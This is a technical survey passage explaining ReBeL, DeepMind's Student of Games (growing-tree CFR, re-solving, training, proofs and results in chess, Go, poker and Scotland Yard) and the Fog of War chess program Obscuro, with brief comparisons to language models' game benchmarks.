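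That difference matters a lot in chess and Go. AlphaZero's search concentrates on promising moves, while ReBeL's looks a fixed distance ahead and includes every move. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, attributes ReBeL's approach to poker's small number of actions per decision. Go has about 250 moves in a typical position, so looking two moves ahead would mean about 62,500 positions. ReBeL's rule of using the same search in training and in matches is another handicap. Schmid and colleagues point out that AlphaZero trains with 800 simulations per move but uses far more in a match, and that strong play in many perfect-information games requires this larger search.

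Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL only on poker and Liar's Dice. Its guarantee covers perfect-information games, so it could be a sound method for both kinds of game, but there is no evidence that it plays chess or Go well.

### One entry for every information state

A move in the referee game is a rule that assigns an action to each of the 52 cards. With three actions per card, there are 3^52, or about 6 × 10^24, such rules even without randomizing. ReBeL avoids listing them because it runs CFR in the original game and updates each information state separately. The computation then grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of information states in a public state, but this is still a serious limit.

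In hold'em, the two players' ranges take up 2,652 of the value network's 2,660 inputs, and the network outputs 1,326 values, one for each two-card hand. A network can handle this easily. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) count more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces in Stratego. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) report that a player in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, may be unable to tell 10^9 positions apart. No network can have an input for each of these. Brown and colleagues called this ReBeL's main limitation and gave a similar chess variant, Recon Chess, as an example of a game it cannot handle.

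The problem would remain even with a better network, because the search covers every information state that the public state allows, including those the player knows to be false. Ann knows her two cards, but her program still has to work out how she would play the other hands, since Ben's best reply depends on that. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, a game with no public information at all. Every information state then belongs to the same public state, so a search from any point has to solve the entire game.

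ReBeL's approach still works well when there are few hidden possibilities. Yu's program for two-against-two Pokémon battles began as an adaptation of ReBeL and now grows its search tree gradually. Each player secretly brings four of six Pokémon, which gives 15 possibilities, and at most six remain once the first two appear. The network therefore outputs at most 15 values. Each Pokémon's strengths are also hidden and can be distributed in about 10^7 ways. That is too many to consider them all, so the program keeps a short list of likely distributions and updates their probabilities after each turn. For simplicity, it assumes that the opponent already knows the program's hidden choices. In matches with open team sheets, which reveal everything about a team except those strengths and the four chosen Pokémon, it won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against human players on a public server and at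 its peak entered the top 500.

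## Student of Games: the algorithm

ReBeL's guarantee covers chess and Go, but its search is ill suited to games with so many moves per position. AlphaZero's search works in those games but not in poker. Student of Games runs CFR, as the poker programs do, on a tree that grows toward promising lines, as AlphaZero's does. A team at DeepMind published it in 2021 as Player of Games, and a revised version appeared in 2023 under the present name. Six of its 13 authors had worked on DeepStack, and it keeps DeepStack's method of re-solving the game at every move.

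Schmid and colleagues trained Student of Games separately for chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, one player moves a fugitive called Mr. X around a map of London with 199 stations, and the other moves five detectives who have 24 rounds to catch him. The detectives can see whether Mr. X takes a taxi, a bus or the subway, but for most of the game they cannot see where he is. His moves are therefore partly hidden, whereas in poker only the cards are.

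### The value-and-policy network

One neural network supplies all the estimates that the search needs. Schmid and colleagues call it a counterfactual value-and-policy network and write it as

f(β) = (v, p)

The network's input β is a public belief state, which consists of the public state and both players' ranges. Its outputs are v, a counterfactual value for every information state of both players, and p, the move probabilities for every information state of the player to act. In poker, it outputs 2,652 values and a separate set of probabilities for each of 1,326 hands. DeepStack used different networks for different stages of a hand, but Student of Games uses one network throughout.

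In chess and Go, where the ranges add no information, v is one number per player and p is a single list of move probabilities. AlphaZero's network has the same outputs, and Student of Games uses that network's architecture and inputs unchanged for both games.

Student of Games uses simpler, six-layer networks for poker and Scotland Yard. They receive public facts, such as the face-up cards or the detectives' positions, along with 2,652 range probabilities in poker and 200 in Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, 199 of the probabilities give the chance that Mr. X is at each station, and the last is for the detectives, whose positions are always known. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) argues that choosing an architecture for each game limits how general Student of Games is. The criticism is fair, since a person still has to decide what the network receives for every new game.

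### Growing-tree CFR

The search, growing-tree CFR, begins with a small tree containing the current public belief state and every public state one move later. It then alternates between improving the policy on the current tree and expanding the tree.

The regret-update phase runs CFR on the current tree. As in DeepStack, the network values each leaf using the ranges that the players' current policies lead to there, but where the game is over, the program uses the actual payoffs. It then carries the values back up the tree and updates the regret of every move. The updates follow CFR+, and the average policy weights iterations linearly, so the tenth counts ten times as much as the first.

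The expansion phase runs one or more simulations:

1. Sample an information state from the ranges at the top of the tree, then a full situation consistent with it. In poker, this deals a hand to each player.
2. Walk down the tree, choosing moves with a mixture of PUCT (AlphaZero's selection rule) and CFR's policy.
3. On reaching a public state outside the tree, stop and add it.
4. Update the visit counts along the path.

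The search samples a deal, as determinization does, but the sample only affects where the tree grows. CFR computes the policy over all the hands each player could hold, so the search never picks a separate plan for each guess about the hidden cards.

The rule for choosing moves during a simulation is

π_select = ½ π_PUCT + ½ π_CFR

If PUCT selects raising, and CFR's policy folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the simulation raises with probability 0.65, calls with 0.30 and folds with 0.05. The PUCT half sends simulations to moves that look strong or have had few visits. The CFR half sends them down lines of play in proportion to how likely those lines are under the current solution. The 2021 paper used CFR's current policy for this half, and the 2023 paper uses its average policy, which changes less from one iteration to the next.

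PUCT uses an average value for each move, but CFR produces counterfactual values, which are weighted by the probability that the opponent reaches the situation. Suppose Ben bets on the last card a tenth of the time, equally often with strong and weak hands. Calling wins Ann 1,200 against the weak hands and loses 600 against the strong ones, so its counterfactual value is 0.05 × 1,200 − 0.05 × 600 = 30. The program divides this by 0.1, the probability that Ben bets, to get an average value of 300.

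In chess and Go, the program adds only the network's highest-rated move to the tree, and later simulations can add others. In poker and Scotland Yard it adds every move, because a good policy may have to mix several of them. In the double-scissors game, for example, if the tree contained only rock and paper for the first player, the best available mixture would be 0.4 rock and 0.6 paper. This loses 0.4 points per round to either paper or scissors, and more iterations of CFR would not help. Scissors is also the move that the equilibrium plays least often, so a program adding moves in order of probability would probably add it last.

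In the 2021 paper, the program added only as many moves as an optimal policy could need to mix. That upper limit depends on how many information states the public state contains. The 2023 version adds every move.

SoG(s, c) denotes a search with s simulations in total and c simulations per regret-update phase. SoG(8000, 10) runs 800 rounds, each with one CFR update and ten simulations. When c is below 1, there are several updates per simulation. SoG(10, 0.01), the setting for the poker matches, runs 100 updates for each of its ten simulations. The poker search therefore mostly refines the policy on a tiny tree, while the chess and Go searches mostly grow a large one.

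Student of Games is much simpler in chess. It has no hidden situations to sample, the ranges are single numbers, and the tree grows one position at a time, as AlphaZero's does. The main remaining difference is that AlphaZero averages the values from its simulations, whereas Student of Games uses regret to adjust the move probabilities at each position. Student of Games also starts every search from scratch, while AlphaZero keeps the visit counts from its previous search.

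### Re-solving from an earlier public state

Like DeepStack, Student of Games re-solves with a limit on what the opponent can win from each information state. DeepStack could always take these limits from its last search, because poker players generally take turns and every bet is visible. In other games, play can reach a public state that the last search never added to its tree, so that search provides no limits for it.

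Student of Games then goes back to the nearest earlier public state that the last search included. It builds a path from there to the current public state, and the network evaluates the other moves along the path as leaves. The opponent could have chosen those moves, so they affect what the opponent's actual choice reveals. The search starts from the earlier state, but the tree grows only below the current one, and the program plays the policy it finds there.

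During the search, Student of Games averages two estimates of the opponent's range. One consists of the information states for which staying currently has a higher value under CFR than leaving for the fixed amount. The other is the range from the previous search. A hand with probability 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other gets 0.2. DeepStack blended the two in the same way, and Schmid and colleagues report that this improves play in practice.

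### Why separate searches must fit together

Re-solving also makes separate searches agree with one another. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of matching pennies to show why this matters. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A random event that both players see then puts the second player in one of two situations, red or blue. The second player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ.

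The second player has many equilibrium policies, because only the average of its choices across the two situations matters. One is to choose heads on red and tails on blue, and another is to do the reverse. A program that searches separately in each situation might find the first policy on red and the second on blue. It would then choose heads every time, and the first player could win every game by choosing heads too.

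The limits in re-solving prevent this. Suppose an earlier search chose heads for red and tails for blue. After red, the first player can then earn 1 with heads and −1 with tails. A new search on red must not let the first player earn more than these amounts, and the only way to keep tails at −1 is to choose heads every time. On blue, the limits force the search to choose tails in the same way.

A common way of testing search programs can miss this problem. Researchers run the program once at each information state, record its policy and compute the policy's exploitability. Šustr and colleagues describe a program that chooses heads in whichever of two information states it meets first, chooses tails in the other, and sticks to those choices. Testing the states in either order gives a policy with zero exploitability. But the program always chooses heads the first time it plays, so an opponent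 who knows this wins the first game.

Their definition of soundness is therefore based on the games a program actually plays. An algorithm is ε-sound if its average result against any opponent, over any number of games, is at least as good as that of some fixed policy within ε of equilibrium. Online Outcome Sampling, the search method whose developers reported convergence to equilibrium, doesn't have this guarantee. Šustr and colleagues showed in two small games that an opponent can exploit it.

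### Training

Student of Games learns by what Schmid and colleagues call sound self-play, in which the program plays both sides and uses re-solving at every decision, just as it does in a match. During each search, the program queries the network about public belief states, and it adds a random selection of these queries to a queue for a separate process to solve. This solver runs a new growing-tree search from each queued state, with both players' ranges fixed, and the resulting values and policy become a training example.

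The solver's searches also query the network, and some of these recursive queries are added to the queue. Without them, the network would learn mostly about public belief states close to actual play, but a search also needs values for lines that the players would avoid. The program adds only a few, because the queue would never empty if each solved query added an average of one or more. In chess, the average is 0.2, so one original query leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 solved queries in total.

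The network can also learn from the final results of games, as AlphaZero does. Training reduces the difference between its values and the targets, with large errors counting less than they would if squared, and the difference between its move probabilities and those from the search. The settings for each game show how much the training differed:

| Setting | Chess | Go | Poker | Scotland Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
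| Queries sent to the solver per search | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| New queries per solved query | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a position trains on the game's result | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of uniformly random play | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Student of Games can take value targets from both game results and solved queries, but its designers chose only one source for each game's main training run. The Go network learned its values from game results, and the networks for the other three games learned theirs from solved queries. Training for Go was therefore close to AlphaZero's, although the team also trained a Go version with recursive queries.

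Schmid and colleagues argue that training would reach the correct values if the program had a perfect memory instead of a network. As in ReBeL's proof, accurate values spread backwards from the end of the game. CFR is deterministic, so a later search that reaches a solved point will make the same query and find the stored answer. Like ReBeL's proof, the argument doesn't cover a real network, which has to generalize from similar cases.

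### Two theorems

Schmid and colleagues proved one theorem about a single search and one about a whole game. The theorem for a single search limits a player's total regret R after T iterations of CFR:

R ≤ Σ |F(Lᵗ)| ε + Σ |S(x)| U √(AT)

The first sum runs over the iterations t, and the second over the public states x inside the final tree. The terms are:

- Lᵗ is the search tree at iteration t, and |F(Lᵗ)| is the number of leaves where the network supplies values.
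- ε is the largest error in the network's values at a leaf.
- |S(x)| is the number of information states the player could be in at x.
- U is the largest difference in counterfactual value between any two policies at an information state.
- A is the largest number of moves at an information state.

Dividing by T gives the average regret. The second part then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the first part does not, so more search on the same tree cannot remove the error caused by an inaccurate network. Growing the tree can help, because the search reaches real payoffs in more places and relies less on the network.

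The theorem assumes that the program never removes a public state from the tree. If a state stays in the tree for 10,000 iterations, its term in the bound is proportional to √10,000 = 100. If it instead enters the tree 100 times and stays for 100 iterations each time, CFR restarts on each visit, and the term is proportional to 100 × √100 = 1,000. A program that kept removing and adding states might never converge.

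The theorem for a whole game covers one initial search followed by D re-solving steps:

Exploitability ≤ (5D + 2) · (Fε + NU√(A/T))

F is now the largest number of leaves in any search tree, and N is the largest total number of information states in one. The factor 5D + 2 accounts for the length of the game. The initial search contributes 2, one for each player's regret. Each re-solving step adds at most 5, of which two come from the players' regrets in the new search, one from the player's regret in the previous search, and two from basing the opponent's limits on self-play values. The bound therefore grows linearly with the length of the game, and errors do not compound from move to move.

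DeepStack also used those self-play values, but its proof did not cover them. Schmid and colleagues closed this gap by proving that using the values weakens the strategy by only a limited amount.

Student of Games also changed how to measure the network's error. In ordinary matching pennies, suppose the first player secretly chooses heads with probability 0.51, and the second player wins by matching. The second player's best reply is to always choose heads, so heads is worth −1 to the first player and tails is worth +1. At 0.49 the values reverse. A network cannot easily learn a function that jumps like this. But if the second player chooses evenly at 0.51, both moves are worth 0 to the first player, and the second player gives up only 0.02 points on average. Under the new measure, a network may match the values of any nearly optimal policy, so its values can change smoothly as the probability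 passes 0.5. In the detailed version of the theorems, ε is the sum of two errors: how far that policy is from optimal, and how far the network is from that policy's values.

The bounds are too loose to guarantee good play at practical settings. With three moves and 1,000 iterations, √(A/T) is 0.055. Even if NU were only as large as the whole range of payoffs, four re-solving steps would multiply this by 22, giving a bound of 1.2 times that range. N also grows with the tree, so more iterations improve the guarantee only once the tree stops growing, which never happens in practice in a large game. The guarantee is weaker still when the program adds one move at a time, as it does in chess and Go. Schmid and colleagues describe this rule as sound in the limit, but they have a finite-time guarantee only when the program adds every move.

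### Running cost

If each iteration adds k public states, the tree contains about kt of them after t iterations. The next CFR update visits them all, so T iterations require about kT²/2 visits. In poker, the program must also rerun the network on every leaf at each update, so the number of network calls also grows with the square of T.

In a perfect-information game, the network has to evaluate each position only once. The program stores the result and multiplies it by the opponent's current probability of reaching that position. With 1,000 iterations that each add one position, this takes about 1,000 network calls, compared with about 500,000 if the program had to re-evaluate every position at each iteration.

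The number of visits still grows with the square of T, even in chess, because each CFR update covers the whole tree, while an AlphaZero simulation follows a single path. Running ten simulations per update reduces the number of visits. With 8,000 simulations, SoG(8000, 10) makes about 3.2 million visits to positions during its updates, while SoG(8000, 1) would make about 32 million. This extra computation, which AlphaZero avoids, is part of what SoG needs for its search to work in poker too.

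### Compared with AlphaZero, DeepStack and ReBeL

Each of the main parts of Student of Games has a close relative in an earlier program. Here is how the four designs differ:

| | AlphaZero | DeepStack | ReBeL | Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | Grows toward promising moves | Fixed depth | Fixed depth | Grows toward promising moves |
| Search method | Averages simulation results | CFR | CFR | CFR |
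| Value training | Results of self-play games | Solved random situations | Its own self-play searches | Solved self-play queries, or game results in Go |
| Link between searches | None needed | Re-solving | Continues from a random iteration | Re-solving, from an earlier state if necessary |

Of the three, ReBeL is the closest to Student of Games, but Student of Games can train with small searches and use much larger ones in matches. Brown and colleagues describe a looser restriction on ReBeL's match search than Schmid and colleagues do. Brown and colleagues write that their method of safe play works however the value network was trained, and could even be used with DeepStack's network. But their theorem requires the network to be accurate at every leaf the search can reach. A search different from the one used in training produces different beliefs, and training doesn't ensure that the network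 is accurate for those beliefs.

Brown and colleagues raise the same objection to re-solving, because its constraints can lead to beliefs that never came up in self-play. Student of Games reduces this risk by re-solving during training too and learning from the queries those searches make. Some risk remains because a larger search in a match still reaches public belief states that the training searches did not. The theorems for Student of Games also assume small errors at every leaf.

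Student of Games uses less poker knowledge than DeepStack, but its poker search still simplifies the betting. A player can have up to 20,000 actions, and the program considers only folding, calling, and raising by one amount. At the start of each hand, it picks that amount at random between half the pot and the whole pot. Schmid and colleagues suggest replacing this simplification with a general method for games with many actions.

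The harder limitation, which ReBeL shares, is that the network and the search have to cover every information state in a public state. This rules out games like Fog of War chess. Schmid and colleagues suggest sampling some of the possibilities instead of listing them all. Zhang and Sandholm later adapted growing-tree CFR to Fog of War chess by running it on individual game positions instead of public states, because the players share so little knowledge.

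## Student of Games: results in four games

Schmid and colleagues measured the exploitability of Student of Games in two games small enough for an exact calculation. They tested it against other programs in chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, which are far too big for that calculation. They report no games against people.

### Exploitability in two small games

One of the small games was Leduc poker, which uses six cards, with three ranks in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card. The players bet, a card is turned face up, and they bet again. A pair wins, and if no one has a pair, the higher card wins. The other small game was a reduced version of Scotland Yard on a map called "glasses". Mr. X starts at station 6, two detectives start at stations 1 and 11, and the game lasts five rounds.

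A program that searches during play has no fixed policy to measure, since its moves can depend on its earlier searches and on random choices inside the search. Schmid and colleagues therefore built 50 policies for each setting. For each policy, they fixed a random seed and ran the search at every public state, starting from the beginning of the game, so that each search took its constraints from the one before it. They then combined the results into one policy and computed its exploitability. If the highest and lowest of the 50 values are close together, the average is a good estimate of the program's exploitability. This method matches real play more closely than running an independent search at each information state, which Šustr and colleagues had criticized.

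All the networks were saved at different points in a single training run, which used 100 simulations per search, and were tested with searches of several sizes. In both games, exploitability fell quickly as training went on, and a given network was less exploitable when the search was larger. The theorem for a single search predicts both effects, because training reduces the network's error and a larger search runs more iterations. The second effect is more interesting because ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search in a match as in training.

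These measurements support the proofs, but both games are tiny. Nobody knows how exploitable Student of Games is in full-size poker or Scotland Yard.

### Chess and Go

To have a fair opponent, the team trained its own copy of AlphaZero with the original settings, on 3,500 TPUs for 800,000 training steps. Student of Games used a similar amount of TPU time. In each tournament, every pair of programs played 200 games, half with each colour.

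The chess tournament included Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the program, with different numbers of processor threads and thinking times. The Go tournament included two older programs, GNU Go and Pachi, which uses MCTS. The table shows the ratings of some opponents and the score that the Elo formula predicts for the strongest version of Student of Games against them. That version was rated 420 in chess, using 60,000 simulations per move, and 1,970 in Go, using 16,000.

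| Game | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected score for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 | 27% |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | 35% |
| Chess | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 455 | 45% |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | 55% |
| Go | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 | 0.1% |
| Go | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2,875 | 0.5% |
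| Go | AlphaZero, 800 simulations | 2,099 | 32% |
| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 | 99.8% |

In chess, Student of Games was 172 Elo points behind AlphaZero with the same number of simulations, so it should score about 27 points in 100 games against it. That is a respectable result for a program whose search also plays poker, but AlphaZero was slightly ahead even with less than a seventh as many simulations. Stockfish played well below full strength because it had at most 16 threads and four seconds per move, far less than in its 2018 match against AlphaZero.

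The Go result is much worse. With equal simulations, Student of Games is rated 1,169 Elo points below AlphaZero, so it should win about one game in 840. Elo predictions can be unreliable for such lopsided pairings, but Student of Games with 16,000 simulations won two of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000, matching the 0.5% that the ratings predict.

Schmid and colleagues judge that Student of Games plays Go at the level of a top human amateur, possibly a professional. This is plausible, since it was about 1,100 rating points stronger than Pachi, but they inferred it from games between programs. Even at that level, it would be weaker than AlphaGo, which had beaten the best professionals several years earlier.

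### The price of generality

Schmid and colleagues suggest that MCTS is more efficient than CFR in perfect-information games, and that the gap to AlphaZero is the price of generality. Their full Go results offer some support for this. The gap grows as both programs search more:

| Simulations per move in Go | AlphaZero | Student of Games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,099 | 1,426 | 673 |
| 2,000 | 2,451 | 1,672 | 779 |
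| 4,000 | 2,643 | 1,796 | 847 |
| 8,000 | 2,875 | 1,902 | 973 |
| 16,000 | 3,139 | 1,970 | 1,169 |

In Go, increasing simulations from 8,000 to 16,000 gained AlphaZero 264 points and Student of Games only 68. In chess, raising simulations from 8,000 to 60,000 produced similar gains, 137 points for AlphaZero and 152 for Student of Games. So if CFR is the cause, it limits the gain from extra simulations much more in Go, where there are many more moves to consider.

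This explanation is a hypothesis, because the two programs differ in other ways. Student of Games trained with 400 simulations per move and AlphaZero with 800, and only AlphaZero reuses its previous search. The gap is already large at 800 simulations, so the Student of Games network may also be weaker. Running AlphaZero's search with that network would help separate these causes, but the paper includes no such experiment.

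Comparing programs by number of simulations also favors Student of Games, because its CFR updates make the same number of simulations take longer. To save time, the team used ten simulations per update in most of these matches, a number they picked by hand. They had expected one simulation per update to play best, but it sometimes did not.

Part of the gap between Student of Games and AlphaZero in Go may come from training. The main Go network learned its values from game results, as AlphaZero's does, but a version trained with recursive queries also played in a separate tournament. That version finished 1,406 rating points behind AlphaZero, compared with 1,169 for the main version. Ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable, but the order of finish also favors the main version. It finished above a copy of AlphaZero that had trained for 200,000 steps and ran 800 simulations, while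 the version with recursive queries finished below that copy.

### Poker

In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot, then the strongest program that anyone could download and play against. The winning margin over 3.1 million hands was 7 ± 3 mbb/h, or 0.7 chips per hand, after the AIVAT correction for luck.

Schmid and colleagues call the 3 a 95% confidence interval in the text but one standard error in the caption of their results table. The true margin is probably between 4 and 10 mbb/h if the text is right, or between about 1 and 13 if the caption is right. Either way, Student of Games very likely has an edge over Slumbot, but a tiny one, since professionals regard 50 as a sizable margin.

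Other poker programs beat Slumbot by more. The table gives winnings in mbb/h, with the margins as listed in the paper:

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 | 434 ± 9 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | – |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | – |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 | 951 ± 96 |
| DeepStack | – | 428 ± 87 |
| ARMAC | – | −460 ± 260 |
| Slumbot, 2016 version | – | −522 ± 50 |

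Modicum, a 2018 program, introduced the depth-limited search later used in Pluribus. Supremus is an improved DeepStack from 2020, and ARMAC learns by self-play and does not search. Apart from the two results for Student of Games, the figures come from other papers, so conditions may have differed. Even so, compared with Student of Games, ReBeL's margin is more than six times as large and Supremus's is 25 times as large.

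The simplified betting is one plausible reason, since Student of Games considers only one raise size per hand, while ReBeL considers up to nine actions per decision. Schmid and colleagues simplified the betting to speed up training and did not test how much this weakened the agent.

The results against local best response, a program that searches for weaknesses in its opponent, are more favourable to Student of Games. Local best response won 522 mbb/h from the 2016 version of Slumbot but lost 434 to Student of Games, about the same as it lost to DeepStack. So Student of Games is probably much harder to exploit than the old Slumbot, although it barely beat the 2019 version in direct play. But in this test local best response can only fold or call, so the results don't show whether Student of Games responds badly to unusual bet sizes, which exposed weaknesses in earlier poker programs. Researchers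 have run the test with other sets of actions, so these figures are not comparable with the 881 mbb/g that local best response lost to ReBeL.

Slumbot won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition but is no longer the strongest program available for public testing. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer program, GTO Wizard AI, beat it by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. That is 194 mbb/h, close to the margin reported for Supremus six years earlier.

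### Scotland Yard

In Scotland Yard, Student of Games played against PimBot, a program written mainly by Pim Nijssen. PimBot uses MCTS with determinization, along with handwritten rules for evaluating positions and playing out games. It was the best program for the game at the time, having won 34 of 50 games against the computer player in the Nintendo DS version.

Schmid and colleagues trained Student of Games on Scotland Yard for up to 17 million steps, many more than in the other games. Using 400 simulations per move, it played 2,000 games against each of several versions of PimBot that searched by different amounts, switching sides halfway. It won 55% of the games against PimBot with ten million simulations. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lead is statistically significant, but it equals only about 35 Elo points.

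PimBot did no better with ten million simulations than with one million, just as extra thinking time did not help the determinization program in Dark Chess. PimBot's simulations also take much less computation than those of Student of Games, which involve a neural network and CFR updates, so the simulation counts, 400 for Student of Games and ten million for PimBot, are a poor guide to the time each program needed.

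Scotland Yard is the only one of the four games in which Student of Games beat the best existing program, and it is also the one researchers had worked on least. Thousands of people have tried to build strong chess programs, while PimBot, the Scotland Yard program, had previously played mostly against a toy-market product. The 55% score against PimBot shows that the search can handle hidden moves as well as hidden cards, but it gives little idea of how Student of Games would do against a strong human player.

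### How unified the method is

The paper's title calls Student of Games "a unified learning algorithm". The search, the re-solving and the proofs are the same for all four games, but much of the rest differs from game to game.

Like AlphaZero, Student of Games needs a separately trained network for each game, but AlphaZero's designers changed almost no settings between games. Schmid and colleagues list 19 training settings for Student of Games, and not one of them has the same value in all four games. Chess and Go share ten of the values, and poker and Scotland Yard share thirteen. Some of the differences are trivial, such as the maximum length of a game. Others are substantial:

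| Setting | Chess | Go | Poker | Scotland Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Weight on matching the search's move probabilities | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight on matching the target values | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Training examples kept in memory | 50 million | 50 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Training steps | 3 million | 1 million | 1.1 million | 17 million |

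The balance between growing the tree and running CFR also differs a thousandfold between the chess and poker matches. The paper does not show how sensitive the results are to these choices, so it is hard to guess how much tuning a fifth game would need.

Poker also required some human judgment about bets. The team chose its range of raise sizes because it resembled what people do and worked well in its experiments.

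The evidence is also limited to games whose hidden possibilities a program can easily list, such as the possible hands in poker or Mr. X's possible locations in Scotland Yard. The results don't show how well Student of Games would play games like Stratego, where the list of information states would be impossibly long.

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and add a third, the large amount of computation used to produce the results. They leave open whether less computation could produce the same level of play. The cost would prevent most research groups from repeating the experiments at full scale.

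### Later tests on both kinds of game

As of late 2026, no other system appears to have reported strong play both in full-size chess or Go and in a large game with hidden information. The best newer programs for hidden information focus on games of that kind. Sokota and colleagues developed general techniques but present their program, Ataraxos, as a Stratego player, and Zhang and Sandholm applied their own techniques to Fog of War chess.

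A September 2026 study by Li and colleagues, in which language models write and improve the code of a search algorithm, comes closest to repeating the test. The resulting searches played games of both kinds, but far worse than dedicated programs. Against those programs at their weakest settings, the searches scored 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a 9 by 9 board and at most 7% in chess. At higher settings the dedicated programs won nearly every game.

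Among games with hidden information, Li and colleagues measured exploitability only in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In Leduc, their best version was exploitable for 0.91 chips per hand, or about 910 mbb/h in the unit Schmid and colleagues use, which is far from equilibrium. They were looking for search methods that work in unfamiliar games without long training, so their study does not show what a method like Student of Games could achieve with more computation.

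Large language models are a different kind of candidate, because the same model can play both chess and poker without separate training for each. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a public platform that ranks them on chess, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Werewolf, a party game about spotting liars. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. But the models play only each other, so the rankings do not show how they would do against Stockfish or a strong poker program.

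Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that the language models they tested could not compete with traditional algorithms at poker. Newer models have narrowed the gap. In results against GTO Wizard AI up to May 2026, collected in Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost by 132 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 170, while Slumbot lost by 194. The site labels the unit as big blinds, but Slumbot's figure matches the one from Provost and colleagues, so the unit must be mbb/h.

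GPT-5.5 therefore lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot, which Student of Games beat by 7 mbb/h. Results against a common opponent do not show which program would win a direct match, and the site gives no margins of error. Still, a general-purpose model was by then at least in the same range as a former champion poker program, though well behind the best one. Game Arena's chess ranking does not include a comparable measurement against a strong engine.

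## Search without common knowledge: Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Student of Games works from a list of everything that either player could know. The list is short in poker and Scotland Yard, but in Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, it is far too long to write down. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm built Obscuro, a program that searches without the full list. In 2024 it beat the top-ranked human player 16–4.

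### Chess in the fog

The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. If something blocks a pawn, the player knows that the square is occupied but not by which piece. Players often don't know that their king is under attack, so there is no check or checkmate, and whoever captures the enemy king wins.

These changes affect even simple positions. *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* (Gehnen and Stannat, 2026) proves that a king and queen can always beat a lone king, but that a king and rook, which can force a win in ordinary chess, cannot guarantee one.

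Randomizing matters from the second move. Suppose White opens by moving a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. White can attack the king by moving the queen to a4, where Black cannot see it, or bring out a knight and keep up the pressure on d5. No single reply protects both the king and the pawn. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that White gains almost a pawn on average by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves per side because a player failed to cover the diagonal between a4 and the king or its mirror image. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are likely consistent with optimal play, which sometimes requires calling a bluff.

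### Knowing what the other player knows

Poker programs begin re-solving by listing the common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set of situations such that every player knows the true one is in it, every player knows that every player knows this, and so on. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) uses a small game to show how large this set can become. A number is drawn at random, each player learns its approximate value, and both then choose heads or tails for payoffs that depend on the number.

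Suppose the number is between 1 and 6. Ann learns which of the groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6} contains it, and Ben learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} does. At the top of the game tree, draw a line between two numbers whenever one of the players cannot tell them apart. The lines form a chain:

1 –Ben– 2 –Ann– 3 –Ben– 4 –Ann– 5 –Ben– 6

If the number is 2, Ann knows it is 2 or 3 and Ben knows it is 1 or 2, so both know it isn't 6. But Ann thinks it could be 3, in which case Ben would think it could be 4. If it were 4, Ann would think it could be 5, and if it were 5, Ben would think it could be 6. Because 6 is four steps from 2, "everyone knows that it isn't 6" stays true if we put "everyone knows that" in front of it twice more, but not three times. So it isn't common knowledge that the number isn't 6, and the common-knowledge set contains all six numbers. With a thousand numbers,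 it would contain all thousand.

In Fog of War chess, such chains link positions that have almost nothing in common. Zhang and Sandholm show two such positions, each reached after two moves per side, that are nine steps apart. They doubt that a program can efficiently check whether two positions belong to the same set.

Common-knowledge sets can also be enormous. Suppose every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, and both players then rearrange their pieces behind the pawns. Each side has 24 squares for eight pieces. The bishops stand on opposite colours, so they can be placed in 12 × 12 ways, and the other six pieces can be placed on the remaining 22 squares in about 13 million ways. A player could therefore face about two billion arrangements of the enemy pieces. Neither side's arrangement is common knowledge, so the common-knowledge set contains at least about 4 × 10^18 positions (two billion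 squared). In heads-up hold'em, it never exceeds about 1.6 million pairs of hands (1,326 × 1,225).

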